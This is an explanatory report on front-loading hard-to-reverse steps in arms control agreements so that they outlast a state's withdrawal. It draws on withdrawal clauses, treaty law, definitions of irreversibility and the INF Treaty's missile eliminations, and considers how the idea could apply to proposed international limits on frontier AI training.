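# Irreversible early performance in arms control and AI agreements: what a state cannot undo by leaving

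## What leaving a treaty ends and what it leaves in place

Most arms control agreements, the treaties in which states limit, reduce or give up weapons, allow a member to leave. Once its exit takes effect, a state is free of the promises it made, but it does not get back whatever it gave up while it was a member. If it cut up a missile in the treaty's second year, that missile is still scrap after the state leaves.

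That difference matters most to states that doubt an agreement will last. Such an agreement may still be worth making if, before anyone leaves, its members take steps that are slow or expensive to undo. Several of the best-known past treaties have ended, so there is a good deal of evidence on this point. The same reasoning may apply to agreements limiting the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), which so far exist only as proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

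### Withdrawal clauses

States usually settle the terms for leaving a treaty before they join it. Most international agreements include exit provisions (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). A provision that lets a member leave by its own decision is called a withdrawal clause.

The wording of withdrawal clauses hardly varies across arms control treaties. A typical example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets either party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests" (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987). The party must give six months' notice and state what the events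 are. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and overseen by the OPCW, has almost the same clause in Article XVI, but requires only 90 days' notice, given to all other members and the United Nations Security Council, among others (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*).

The verb "decides" lets the leaving state judge for itself whether the events are extraordinary, and the clause has no role for a court or a vote of the other members. Hajnoczi (2023), in *Legal Reflections on the Irreversibility of Nuclear Disarmament*, points out that no treaty explains "extraordinary events" further, leaving wide room for interpretation, though a state must still use the clause in good faith. Other governments can dispute an exit, as many did when North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in Hajnoczi's view such a dispute does not bring the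 departed member back.

Withdrawal clauses differ more in their notice periods than in their wording. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, while the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, requires twelve. During negotiations on the 2017 treaty, Chile proposed forbidding withdrawal altogether, but other states would not accept it. If a treaty has no exit clause, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The state must give at least twelve months' notice.

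A notice period gives the other members time to react, and the leaving state legally remains a member until the period ends. But a state that has decided to leave may stop observing the treaty's limits sooner, so the notice period is a poor guide to how long restraint will last. The United States announced on 1 February 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty, and its exit took effect on 2 August. According to *INF Treaty*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States suspended its compliance at the start of those six months, after years of accusing Russia of violations that Russia denied, and Russia suspended its own observance on 2 February. Both remained parties until August, but neither still treated the limits as binding.

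### Continuing and completed obligations

Leaving a treaty ends a state's continuing obligations but does not undo those it has completed. A continuing obligation binds a state for as long as it is a member, such as the duty not to build a certain missile. A completed obligation is one the state has met by a single act, such as destroying a missile. Article I of the INF Treaty includes both kinds of duty in one sentence, requiring the parties to eliminate their missiles and not to have such missiles thereafter. The ban on having, making and flight-testing them ended with the treaty in 2019. The two sides had already destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and the end of the treaty did not restore them.

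When a state leaves a treaty, the law of treaties does not require anyone to undo what that state has already done under it. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, leaving releases the state from further performance but does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that earlier performance created. But if the treaty was never valid, for instance because one side obtained the other's consent by fraud, the injured party may require the other to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without the treaty.

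The case is harder when only one side has begun to carry out the treaty. Several governments raised this problem while the International Law Commission was preparing its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the text that became the Vienna Convention. The Commission had some sympathy with the idea of an equitable adjustment between the parties, but it thought the circumstances varied too much for a general rule and left the matter to good faith. A state that destroys its weapons first cannot count on the law of treaties for compensation if its rival then leaves.

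Article 70 also does not stop the leaving state from building new missiles. Mainly the physical absence of the old ones outlasts its exit, and only for as long as the state is unable or unwilling to replace them. For the same reason, completing an obligation does not always have a lasting effect. The INF Treaty required each side to move its deployed shorter-range missiles to elimination facilities within 90 days of entry into force. Moving the missiles and destroying them there were both single acts, but a state could have undone the move by driving the missiles back, while undoing the destruction would have required manufacturing new ones.

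### Front-loading and two alternatives

Front-loading means scheduling an agreement's hardest-to-reverse acts early, so that they are complete before any party is likely to leave. An agreement that begins with a data exchange and a promise of restraint is not front-loaded, however quickly the parties do both, because a state that leaves can drop the promise and has lost no capability by sharing the data.

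How early a state must perform depends on when it might plausibly leave. The INF Treaty gave its parties three years to destroy their missiles and allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, so a party that gave notice on the first day could have left thirty months before the final deadline. Neither did, and the treaty outlasted the destruction by some 28 years. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles only in 2023, so for a quarter of a century a state with stocks remaining could have left on 90 days' notice and kept whatever it had not yet destroyed. Front-loading can shorten this period, but destruction takes time, so some exposure will remain.

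Negotiators can also make exit matter less by writing duties that continue to bind a state after it leaves. Article 70 allows this because its rule applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. The International Law Commission cited a 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships, under which liability for a nuclear accident continues for a certain period after the convention ends if the ship was licensed while it was in force. The Commission also cited the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state that leaves is still answerable for what it did as a member.

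Some arms control treaties also leave milder obligations in place after a state withdraws. A state that leaves the Chemical Weapons Convention must still observe other relevant rules of international law, in particular the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is party to an armed conflict when its twelve-month notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. All of these obligations are still promises, which may make rearming harder legally and diplomatically but don't remove a government's means of breaking them.

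The other way is to penalise departure. Hajnoczi regards strong sanctions by the international community as the only way to make leaving, or cheating, as costly and unattractive as possible. Sanctions can apply to any kind of obligation, including a duty not to build something that does not exist yet. But other states have to impose them when a state leaves or cheats, perhaps many years after signature and perhaps against a major trading partner. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an AI agreement among the NATO states and China whose members cannot switch off one another's computing equipment. He argues that the great powers would then have little material reason to comply, and that their main reason would be to avoid damage to their reputation.

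The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than a penalty. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. If it later tries to build such AI, it faces "protective actions". Like front-loading, this aims at a physical result, but it requires the state's help at the end, when the state has the least reason to cooperate. A front-loaded agreement gets the physical work done while the members still want the agreement, so it needs nothing from a state that is leaving.

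A treaty can combine early destruction, duties that outlive membership and a threat of sanctions. But only early destruction leaves the departing state with less than it had even if it ignores every rule and nobody punishes it.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights until the model is good at its task. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), treats weights as one part of a model's parameters, the full set of values it learns. A leading model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. They are stored as files, and anyone who can read the files can copy them. A model is called open-weight if its developer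 publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as one multiplication. As a rough formula,

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × training time in seconds,

where the speed is the one the chips actually sustain and not their advertised maximum. Suppose, as a round figure for illustration, that a chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would then keep one chip busy for about 63 years, or a thousand chips for a little over three weeks. A state with fewer chips can reach the same total if it is willing to wait.

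Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low by 2025 standards. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less training compute (algorithmic progress). For that reason, their draft also restricts some kinds of research.

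AI accelerators, or AI chips, are specialised processors for training and running AI models. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at the same time. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is designed more narrowly for the mathematics that AI models use most. An accelerator needs a host server with ordinary processors and memory. Developers install thousands of accelerators in data centres, which are large buildings with the power, cooling and networking to make them work together. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, the largest group that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

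Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre to date took about that long. He worries that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips and start to build, and he reasons that members should be free to respond before it catches up. He would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing such AI. Scher and colleagues, who propose twelve months' notice, worry more about what the leaving state itself might do.

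An AI agreement could require its members to delete weights, destroy accelerators or close data centres. A state can finish each of these by a given date, as it can finish destroying missiles. But someone may have kept a copy of the weights, a developer that still has its chips can train another model, and factories go on producing new chips. The remaining questions are which acts stay done after a state has left, for how long, and whether any such acts exist in AI.

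## What "irreversible" means: the cost, time and visibility of rebuilding

Diplomats call a disarmament step irreversible when they expect it to last. Such steps are rarely irreversible in the literal sense, because a state that has built a weapon once can usually build it again. Specialists therefore treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, judging it by how much money, time and effort a state would need to restore what it gave up, and whether other states would notice the attempt.

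### From missiles to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union put the idea into practice in their arms control talks late in the Cold War. The talks dealt with delivery vehicles, such as the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear warheads, because negotiators found it easier to write counting rules for them than for the warheads. Mayhew and Sokov explain in *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility* that the negotiators also had to prevent either side from restoring its lost capability quickly or in secret. The INF Treaty and START I, the later treaty on long-range weapons, therefore prescribed how to destroy or alter the weapons and gave each side the right to inspect the other's work.

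In the 1990s the United States and Russia applied the idea to fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. At their January 1994 summit, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin committed to making nuclear reductions transparent and irreversible, and a joint working group then looked for ways to do it. According to Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2022), a conference background paper, the group particularly wanted to stop either side from building new weapons with material it had declared surplus. This aim was narrow, because a state could lock away all its surplus plutonium and still make fresh plutonium for new warheads.

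Even so, Russia and the United States could not always agree on what would make a step irreversible. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States. Mayhew and Sokov count that step as irreversible once American power stations had used the fuel. A second agreement, signed in 2000, required each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. The two governments argued over whether the proposed methods were irreversible, and had not settled the question when Russia suspended the agreement in 2016.

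The word reached a much larger group of states through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and whose nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament. Norway and the United Kingdom's *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2021) traces how this happened. The word is not in the treaty, and first appeared in an agreed final document at the 2000 review conference, one of the meetings members hold about every five years. The members adopted 13 practical steps towards disarmament, and the fifth applied "the principle of irreversibility" to nuclear disarmament and related arms control. In 2010 all the members committed to applying irreversibility, verifiability and transparency when they carry out their treaty obligations. They also encouraged work on binding arrangements to verify that surplus fissile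 material had permanently left military use.

Neither document defines the term. Norway and the United Kingdom found that governments used it differently and that very few reported in any detail how they applied it. France was more specific than most, putting the cost of dismantling its former plants for making weapons material at €6 billion.

The 2010 text is the latest that the members have agreed on. According to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, their conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each ended in deadlock over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. At the 2026 conference, 39 states signed Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*. The United Kingdom was the only signatory with nuclear weapons.

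### A scale of cost and difficulty

Most later work starts from a definition proposed in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), a study for VERTIC, a London research group on treaty verification. In the dictionary sense, a step is irreversible if nobody can undo it. The study argues that no disarmament step can meet that standard while states keep the knowledge and industry to rearm, so it defines irreversibility as "the costs and difficulty of reversal". It cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had argued that, for environmental and public health harms, the useful question is what it would cost to reverse an effect.

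Their definition gives a scale of irreversibility. At the low end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps the components, the fissile material and the factories. At the high end, it gives up its weapons and every means of making them. A state's position depends on what it has left, above all how much weapons-usable material it holds, how much of that is already made into warhead cores, and whether it can produce more. Its warhead assembly facilities and delivery missiles also count.

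Cliff and colleagues also distinguish irreversibility from verification. Inspectors can confirm that a state has closed a plant, and the fear of detection may discourage the state from reopening it, but inspection does not make the plant any harder to reopen.

Other specialists added time and visibility to the definition. In 2018 the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of governments and experts, issued a discussion paper with four criteria: the cost, difficulty and time of restoring a capability, and the likelihood that others would detect the work. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) also treats time, the risk of detection and international sanctions as costs. It is more useful to separate money from time, because a rich state may care little about the money and still be unable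 to shorten the time by much. Restoration cost is what a state must spend to regain the capability it gave up, or an equivalent one. Restoration time is how long it needs to do so from the day it starts.

*The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Muti, Christopher and Stott, 2023) points out that a single step can be easier or harder to reverse than a whole programme. A state that dilutes its highly enriched uranium or ships it abroad will need more time and money to reverse that step than one that seals the uranium in a store at home. But a state that only seals its uranium may still be far from a weapon if it has also dismantled its enrichment machines and removed the equipment for working uranium metal. It would have to reverse several steps, which would give other states more chances to notice early.

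A state can train staff while it rebuilds a factory, but it cannot shape warhead cores before it has the metal. Restoration time is therefore the length of the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order, not the sum of the time each task takes. Destroying a plant on that chain delays the state, but destroying one it could rebuild in the meantime may only cost it money.

There is no agreed point on the scale at which a step becomes irreversible. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, can stop monitoring material that is "practically irrecoverable", but its rules do not define the phrase. Mayhew and colleagues report that attempts to set technical thresholds failed, partly because nuclear waste comes in so many forms and concentrations. The agency's members had already remarked in 1964 that an operation could be technically feasible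 but economically unacceptable.

### The whole weapons complex

A count of destroyed weapons does not show how quickly a state could replace them. Norway and the United Kingdom therefore distinguish between removing existing weapons or material and restricting the capacity to produce more. This distinction applies to any kind of weapon. The stock is the finished items a state holds, and the production capacity is the plant, material and knowledge it can use to make more.

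In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Nick Ritchie of the University of York argues that a disarming state has to undo the whole weapons complex that produces its warheads, as well as the warheads themselves. The complex consists of materials, equipment, people's skills, organisations, and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. It breaks down unless the government keeps paying for these parts and keeps them working together.

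How hard it is for a state to rebuild a weapons programme depends on how far the programme has declined. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from research on abandoned technologies. In weak decline, a state stops making or using a weapon but keeps everything else in place, so it can restart fairly easily. In strong decline, the equipment is gone, the skilled people have left and the remaining parts no longer work together. A state can still rebuild after strong decline, but with great difficulty.

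Much of the difficulty comes from tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down. When experienced staff retire without passing it on, their successors must relearn it by practice. Ritchie's main example is the United States in the 1990s. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, the armed forces offered fewer nuclear careers, and the weapons laboratories lost expertise. Critics complained of "structural disarmament", and the government eventually acted to stop the decline. Neglect alone can therefore lengthen a state's restoration time. But neglect is a poor substitute for scheduled destruction, because it works slowly and a government that notices the problem can correct it.

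Ritchie also separates a state's capacity to rearm from its intent. Intent can weaken if people come to see a weapon as useless or shameful, as many now see chemical weapons. Destroying equipment early reduces a state's capacity, but its intent still depends on politics.

### Is the word a fiction?

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction" in *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024). He argues that states built nuclear weapons from nothing once and can do it again. He expects the second attempt to be much easier because everyone now knows that it is possible and many people understand the basics. He sees no moral force in demanding what no state can deliver. He grants that it is useful to ask how difficult, slow and expensive rearmament would be, but says the word "irreversibility" sounds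 too absolute to describe these matters of degree.

People who use the word "irreversible" mostly agree with Ford on the facts. Cliff and colleagues wrote in 2011 that all disarmament actions are reversible, some more easily than others. Ritchie regards complete irreversibility as an ideal that a state can approach but not reach. Mayhew and colleagues report broad agreement among specialists that, on technical grounds, no nuclear disarmament is truly irreversible. Ford's objection therefore applies to irreversibility as an absolute, but not to measuring it by the cost and time of rebuilding.

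His own evidence supports the scale. He complains that the United States shrank its weapons infrastructure so far after the Cold War that it cannot now produce significant numbers of additional warheads, and that rebuilding is "difficult, slow, and expensive". If rebuilding is slow even for the United States, which has decades of experience, ample money and a large arsenal, then knowing that a weapon is possible is only a small part of being able to make one.

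Ford draws the opposite lesson for policy. He thinks this weakness has encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals, and, like many governments, he would rather keep some ability to reverse disarmament. But his argument, like the case for front-loading, assumes that rivals watch how long a state would need to rebuild and act on what they see.

His criticism does mean that anyone who calls a step irreversible has to be more specific, because the label alone gives the parties to an agreement very little information. They need an estimate of how long a state would take, and how much it would have to spend, to regain a stated capability starting from what it has left.

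### The argument for front-loading

The argument has four premises:

1. Leaving an agreement does not bring back what a state has destroyed.
2. Rebuilding it, or building an equivalent, takes money and time.
3. The cost deters the state from leaving, or the time delays the effects of its exit.
4. The other parties can use the delay to respond.

Cliff and colleagues imagine a state that gives up its last nuclear weapon and decides a year later, perhaps under new leaders, to rebuild. If the state had left its fissile material and enrichment plants until the end, it would hardly have had time to get rid of them, and it could rearm promptly. If it had eliminated them while it was still reducing its arsenal, rebuilding would take much longer. Cliff and colleagues therefore advise states to take such steps as soon as possible, even before they have disarmed completely.

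The delay in rebuilding can be useful even if no state leaves the agreement. If governments know roughly how long a rival would need to rebuild, they can plan around that period and worry less about sudden threats. Cliff and colleagues regard this predictability as arguably the most important benefit of irreversible steps.

Whether the delay is long enough depends on two other periods: how long the rebuilding goes unnoticed, and how long the other parties then need to respond. Muti and colleagues accordingly want disarmament steps that take a long time to reverse, together with inspections that catch the first moves. A simple test combines the three periods. Protection holds while

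restoration time − time before others notice > time others need to respond.

The first two periods start on the day the state begins to rebuild, and the third starts when others notice. In an invented example, two states have destroyed the same number of missiles. State A has also demolished the factory that made them, while State B has kept its factory and uses it to make a smaller missile that the agreement permits.

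| Invented figures, in months | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration time | 36 | 14 |
| Time before others notice | 8 | 4 |
| Time left to respond | 28 | 10 |
| Time others need to respond | 18 | 18 |
| Result | Passes by 10 months | Fails by 8 months |

Better inspection would not help against State B. Even if its rivals noticed the rebuilding on the first day, they would have 14 months to respond and need 18. They would have to prepare a faster response, or negotiate an agreement that covers the factory as well as the missiles. State A's rivals could overlook the rebuilding for well over a year and still respond in time.

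Formal notice of withdrawal can add to the margin. If State A gives six months' notice and starts to rebuild only when its exit takes effect, its rivals have 42 months from the announcement, compared with 36 if it starts on the day it gives notice.

How long rebuilding takes also depends on what counts as restored. A state may finish its first missile long before it has replaced the whole force. For ordinary missiles, the other parties might measure the time until the state has enough to change the military balance. For nuclear warheads, that number could be very small.

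### Where the argument can fail

Leaving an agreement does not restore what a state has destroyed, but the state may have kept items it never declared, even if it destroyed everything it did declare. Whether the state declared everything it had is the question of completeness. The restoration time for a hidden missile is close to zero. Muti and colleagues want inspectors to establish at the outset what a state owns and can make, so that they can recognise later discrepancies. They warn that this is hard at old facilities, where decades of activity leave uncertainties that may have innocent explanations. Material in sealed storage poses a different problem, because everyone knows about it but nothing physical stops a state that has left from breaking the seals.

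Rebuilding may also cost less than it appears, because the state may want newer weapons than those it destroyed. If it planned to retire its old missiles and buy a new model anyway, it loses only their remaining years of service by destroying them early. Its restoration time then depends on when the new model is ready, which may be soon if development is well advanced. An agreement can forbid work on the new model, but that is a continuing obligation, which ends when the state leaves.

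An estimate of rebuilding time or cost made when an agreement is signed can later become too low or too high. Rebuilding takes longer once skilled staff are lost, but technical progress can shorten it, and the cost of training a replacement AI model keeps falling.

The cost of rebuilding will not deter every state from leaving. Ritchie accepts that a disarmed state will probably succeed in rearming if it makes this a national priority regardless of time, difficulty and expense. The standard withdrawal clause, which lets a state leave when its supreme interests are at risk, is written for such cases. High restoration costs may hold back a government that finds an agreement inconvenient, but one that fears for the country's survival is likely to pay them. Early destruction then only delays its rebuilding, and it can shorten the delay by spending more, for instance on night shifts or several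 production lines at once. The other parties should therefore estimate how long restoration would take under an emergency programme, not under normal peacetime purchasing.

The state may also begin rebuilding in secret, before it announces that it is leaving. Secrecy usually slows the work. Muti and colleagues note that a state may have to build hidden facilities instead of using existing ones, and buy equipment through illegal channels. But secrecy can delay detection by more than it delays the work. Suppose that State A needs 48 months to rebuild in secret instead of 36, and that its rivals notice after 34 months instead of eight. The rivals then have 14 months left and still need 18, so a case that passed before now fails. If State A gives its six months' notice in month 34, it will have its missiles back eight months after its exit takes effect.

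IAEA inspectors failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and the agency afterwards developed new tools for finding undeclared activities. Such measures are intrusive, and Muti and colleagues expect that negotiators of a future disarmament agreement would have to compromise on them. The duty to admit inspectors also ends when a state leaves the agreement. The other states then have to rely on satellites and spies unless another agreement still gives them access.

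The response itself can be too slow. Suppose State A's main rival destroyed the same missiles and the same kind of factory, and its only response is to rebuild them. It also needs 36 months, and it starts eight months late, when it first notices State A rebuilding. Destroying more on both sides would slow both states equally, so the rival would still be behind for eight months. It may accept that if State A could gain little in eight months. Otherwise it needs a quicker response, such as sanctions, help from allies or other weapons that the agreement let it keep.

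Governments also have to be willing to act. Cliff and colleagues stress that monitoring can reveal rearmament but cannot prevent it, and that it needs to be backed by penalties. Evidence of secret work is often ambiguous, and a state accused of rebuilding will probably deny it. In the original example, State A's rivals had ten months to spare, so they will not be ready in time if they take longer than that to agree on what the evidence means.

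## Destroying a whole class of missiles: the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty is one of the most direct tests of the argument for front-loading. Within three years, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed every missile they had declared. The treaty collapsed 28 years later. Both the United States and Russia have since fielded new missiles of the kind it banned, so it is possible to compare what they lost with what they have regained.

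### The Elimination Protocol

The rules for destroying the missiles are in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, which accompanied the 1987 treaty. One of its stated purposes is "to preclude the possibility of restoration", and it prescribes a method for each type of missile, launcher and transport vehicle.

A ballistic missile consists mostly of rocket stages, each with its own motor and fuel. The owner had to burn or blow up the stages of solid-fuelled missiles, then burn, crush, flatten or blow up any fuel, nozzles and motor casings that survived. It also had to crush or flatten the front section, which had carried the warhead. The older Soviet SS-4 and SS-5 used liquid fuel, so workers cut off the engine nozzles and cut the propellant tanks in half. Cruise missiles fly like small pilotless aircraft. Workers sliced their bodies in two lengthwise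 and cut off the wings and tail.

Many of the cuts had to be "at locations that are not assembly joints". Assembly joints are where the factory fastens parts together, so a mechanic could refit a wing that had come off at a joint but not one sawn through elsewhere.

The same rule applied to the launch vehicles. Workers removed the mechanism that raises the missile and cut each of its components into roughly equal halves, away from the joints. They also cut the American chassis in two. But they removed only the SS-20 launcher's supports and at least 78 centimetres of frame behind the rear axle, which left most of the vehicle in one piece. START I used such alterations much more.

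Neither country could destroy a missile or launcher unless the other's inspectors were there. Just before the work began, an inspector confirmed the type and number of items and could look inside closed launch canisters. If the owner was burning a stage, the inspector first checked that it carried no measuring instruments, then watched until the fire was out. The check ensured that the owner could not use the burn as an engine test. Afterwards, the leader of the inspection team and a representative of the owner signed a record.

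The inspectors paid attention to small discrepancies. At an air base in Arizona, a Soviet team noticed that some cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the treaty's photographs. Stephen Boyd, an officer who escorted Soviet teams, thought they were worried that the United States had more models than it had declared, which it did not. His interview appears in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency.

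The treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them during the first six months. The Soviet Union fired 72 SS-20s from two bases in the east of the country, and the United States fired none. Each side had to launch its missiles one at a time, at least six hours apart, and ignite every stage. It could not use them as targets for missile defences or collect flight data, except unencrypted data for range safety. Without these rules, a country could have used the launches as a test programme.

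### Numbers and deadlines

The deadlines depended on range. Each side had 18 months to destroy its shorter-range missiles, which could fly 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and three years to destroy its intermediate-range missiles, which could fly up to 5,500. Harahan gives these totals and dates:

| Missile | Owner | Number destroyed | Last one destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shorter range, due by 30 November 1989* | | | |
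| Pershing IA | United States | 169 | 6 July 1989 |
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | 718 | 25 July 1989 |
| SS-23 | Soviet Union | 239 | 27 October 1989 |
| *Intermediate range, due by 1 June 1991* | | | |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | 80 | 1988–89 |
| SS-5 | Soviet Union | 6 | 16 August 1989 |
| SS-4 | Soviet Union | 149 | 22 May 1990 |
| BGM-109G cruise missile | United States | 443 | 1 May 1991 |
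| Pershing II | United States | 234 | 6 May 1991 |
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 | 12 May 1991 |

The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, for a total of 2,692. The Soviet share was even larger when measured in warheads, because each SS-20 carried three and every American missile carried one.

Both governments met their deadlines, but they left many of the missiles at the centre of the dispute until last. NATO had brought the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile to Europe in response to the SS-20. At the end of the second year, the Soviet Union still had 200 of its 654 SS-20s, and the United States still had 351 of its 677 intermediate-range missiles. If either government had stopped then, it would have kept a substantial part of its most modern force. The treaty lasted for decades and required all the missiles to be destroyed in the first three years,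 but a state worried about early exit would have wanted the most modern ones destroyed first.

### What the treaty spared

Before a missile reached the elimination site, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and guidance elements and reuse them in weapons the treaty did not cover (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). The treaty therefore did not require either side to give up fissile material or reduce the number of warheads it could deploy on other missiles.

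Most of the production capacity also survived. The treaty banned making the missiles but did not require either side to demolish factories. Instead, each side could station inspectors at one plant on the other's territory for up to 13 years. Americans watched the gates at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah that had made Pershing II motors. Votkinsk went on assembling longer-range missiles, which the treaty allowed.

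The ban covered only ground-launched weapons. Both countries could still build cruise and ballistic missiles of the same range for ships, submarines and aircraft, and they could test these from a fixed launcher on land. The American BGM-109G was a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy kept. In Ritchie's terms this was weak decline, because the forces gave up one way of using the technology while engineers continued to practise nearly all the skills behind it.

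The treaty did not cover INF-range missiles owned by other countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), Germany, Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs in the 1990s, and Slovakia finished destroying its missiles in 2000. Bulgaria, the last owner in Eastern Europe, destroyed its missiles with American money in 2002, more than eleven years after the last SS-20 was destroyed.

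### The disputed Russian missile

The right to inspect ended in May 2001. According to US intelligence, Russia began secretly developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. In the American account, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, Russia disguised the tests by first flying the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile of the forbidden range.

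Russia at first denied that the missile existed and later said that its range was less than 480 kilometres. It also made accusations of its own, in particular that American missile defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 it offered to put the 9M729 on display. The United States refused, because inspectors cannot tell from a stationary missile how far it can fly, and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers.

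On the American account, Russia began developing the missile about a decade before fielding it in December 2016. According to press reports, the first tests took place in 2008, and American officials noticed activity of concern that year. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014, but did not announce research on a ground-launched missile of its own until December 2017, a year after the Russian deployment. By the test set out in the previous section, the roughly eight years between detection and deployment were probably enough to prepare a military response. The United States used most of that time for diplomacy, which did not stop the deployment.

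The low military stakes may explain part of the delay. James Mattis, soon to become US defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", although he thought it increased the risk to allies. President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, citing Russia's violation and the missiles of China, which had never been a party to the treaty. The US withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

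### New missiles since 2019

For six years after the treaty ended, Russia held itself to a looser promise. President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia would not deploy missiles of INF range in any region until American ones arrived there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (2025). On 4 August 2025 the foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by these "self-restrictions", the state news agency TASS reported. The ministry cited in particular American plans to station two new missile systems, Typhon and Dark Eagle, in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025). Russia had not destroyed any missiles under the moratorium, so it lost nothing by ending it.

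The first American test came on 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, when a Tomahawk fired from a ground launcher flew more than 500 kilometres. The Army then built Typhon, a trailer-mounted launcher that can fire Tomahawks, and first sent it abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines. A launcher went to Japan in September 2025, and Beijing objected (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). The Army fired a Tomahawk from Typhon during an exercise in the Philippines in spring 2026 (Chavez, 2026, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*).

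Dark Eagle took longer. It carries a glider that manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound, and has a reported range of 1,725 miles (about 2,800 kilometres), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026). The Army had planned to field the first battery in 2023, but testing problems delayed it. In November 2026 a general described it as "fully fielded", according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*.

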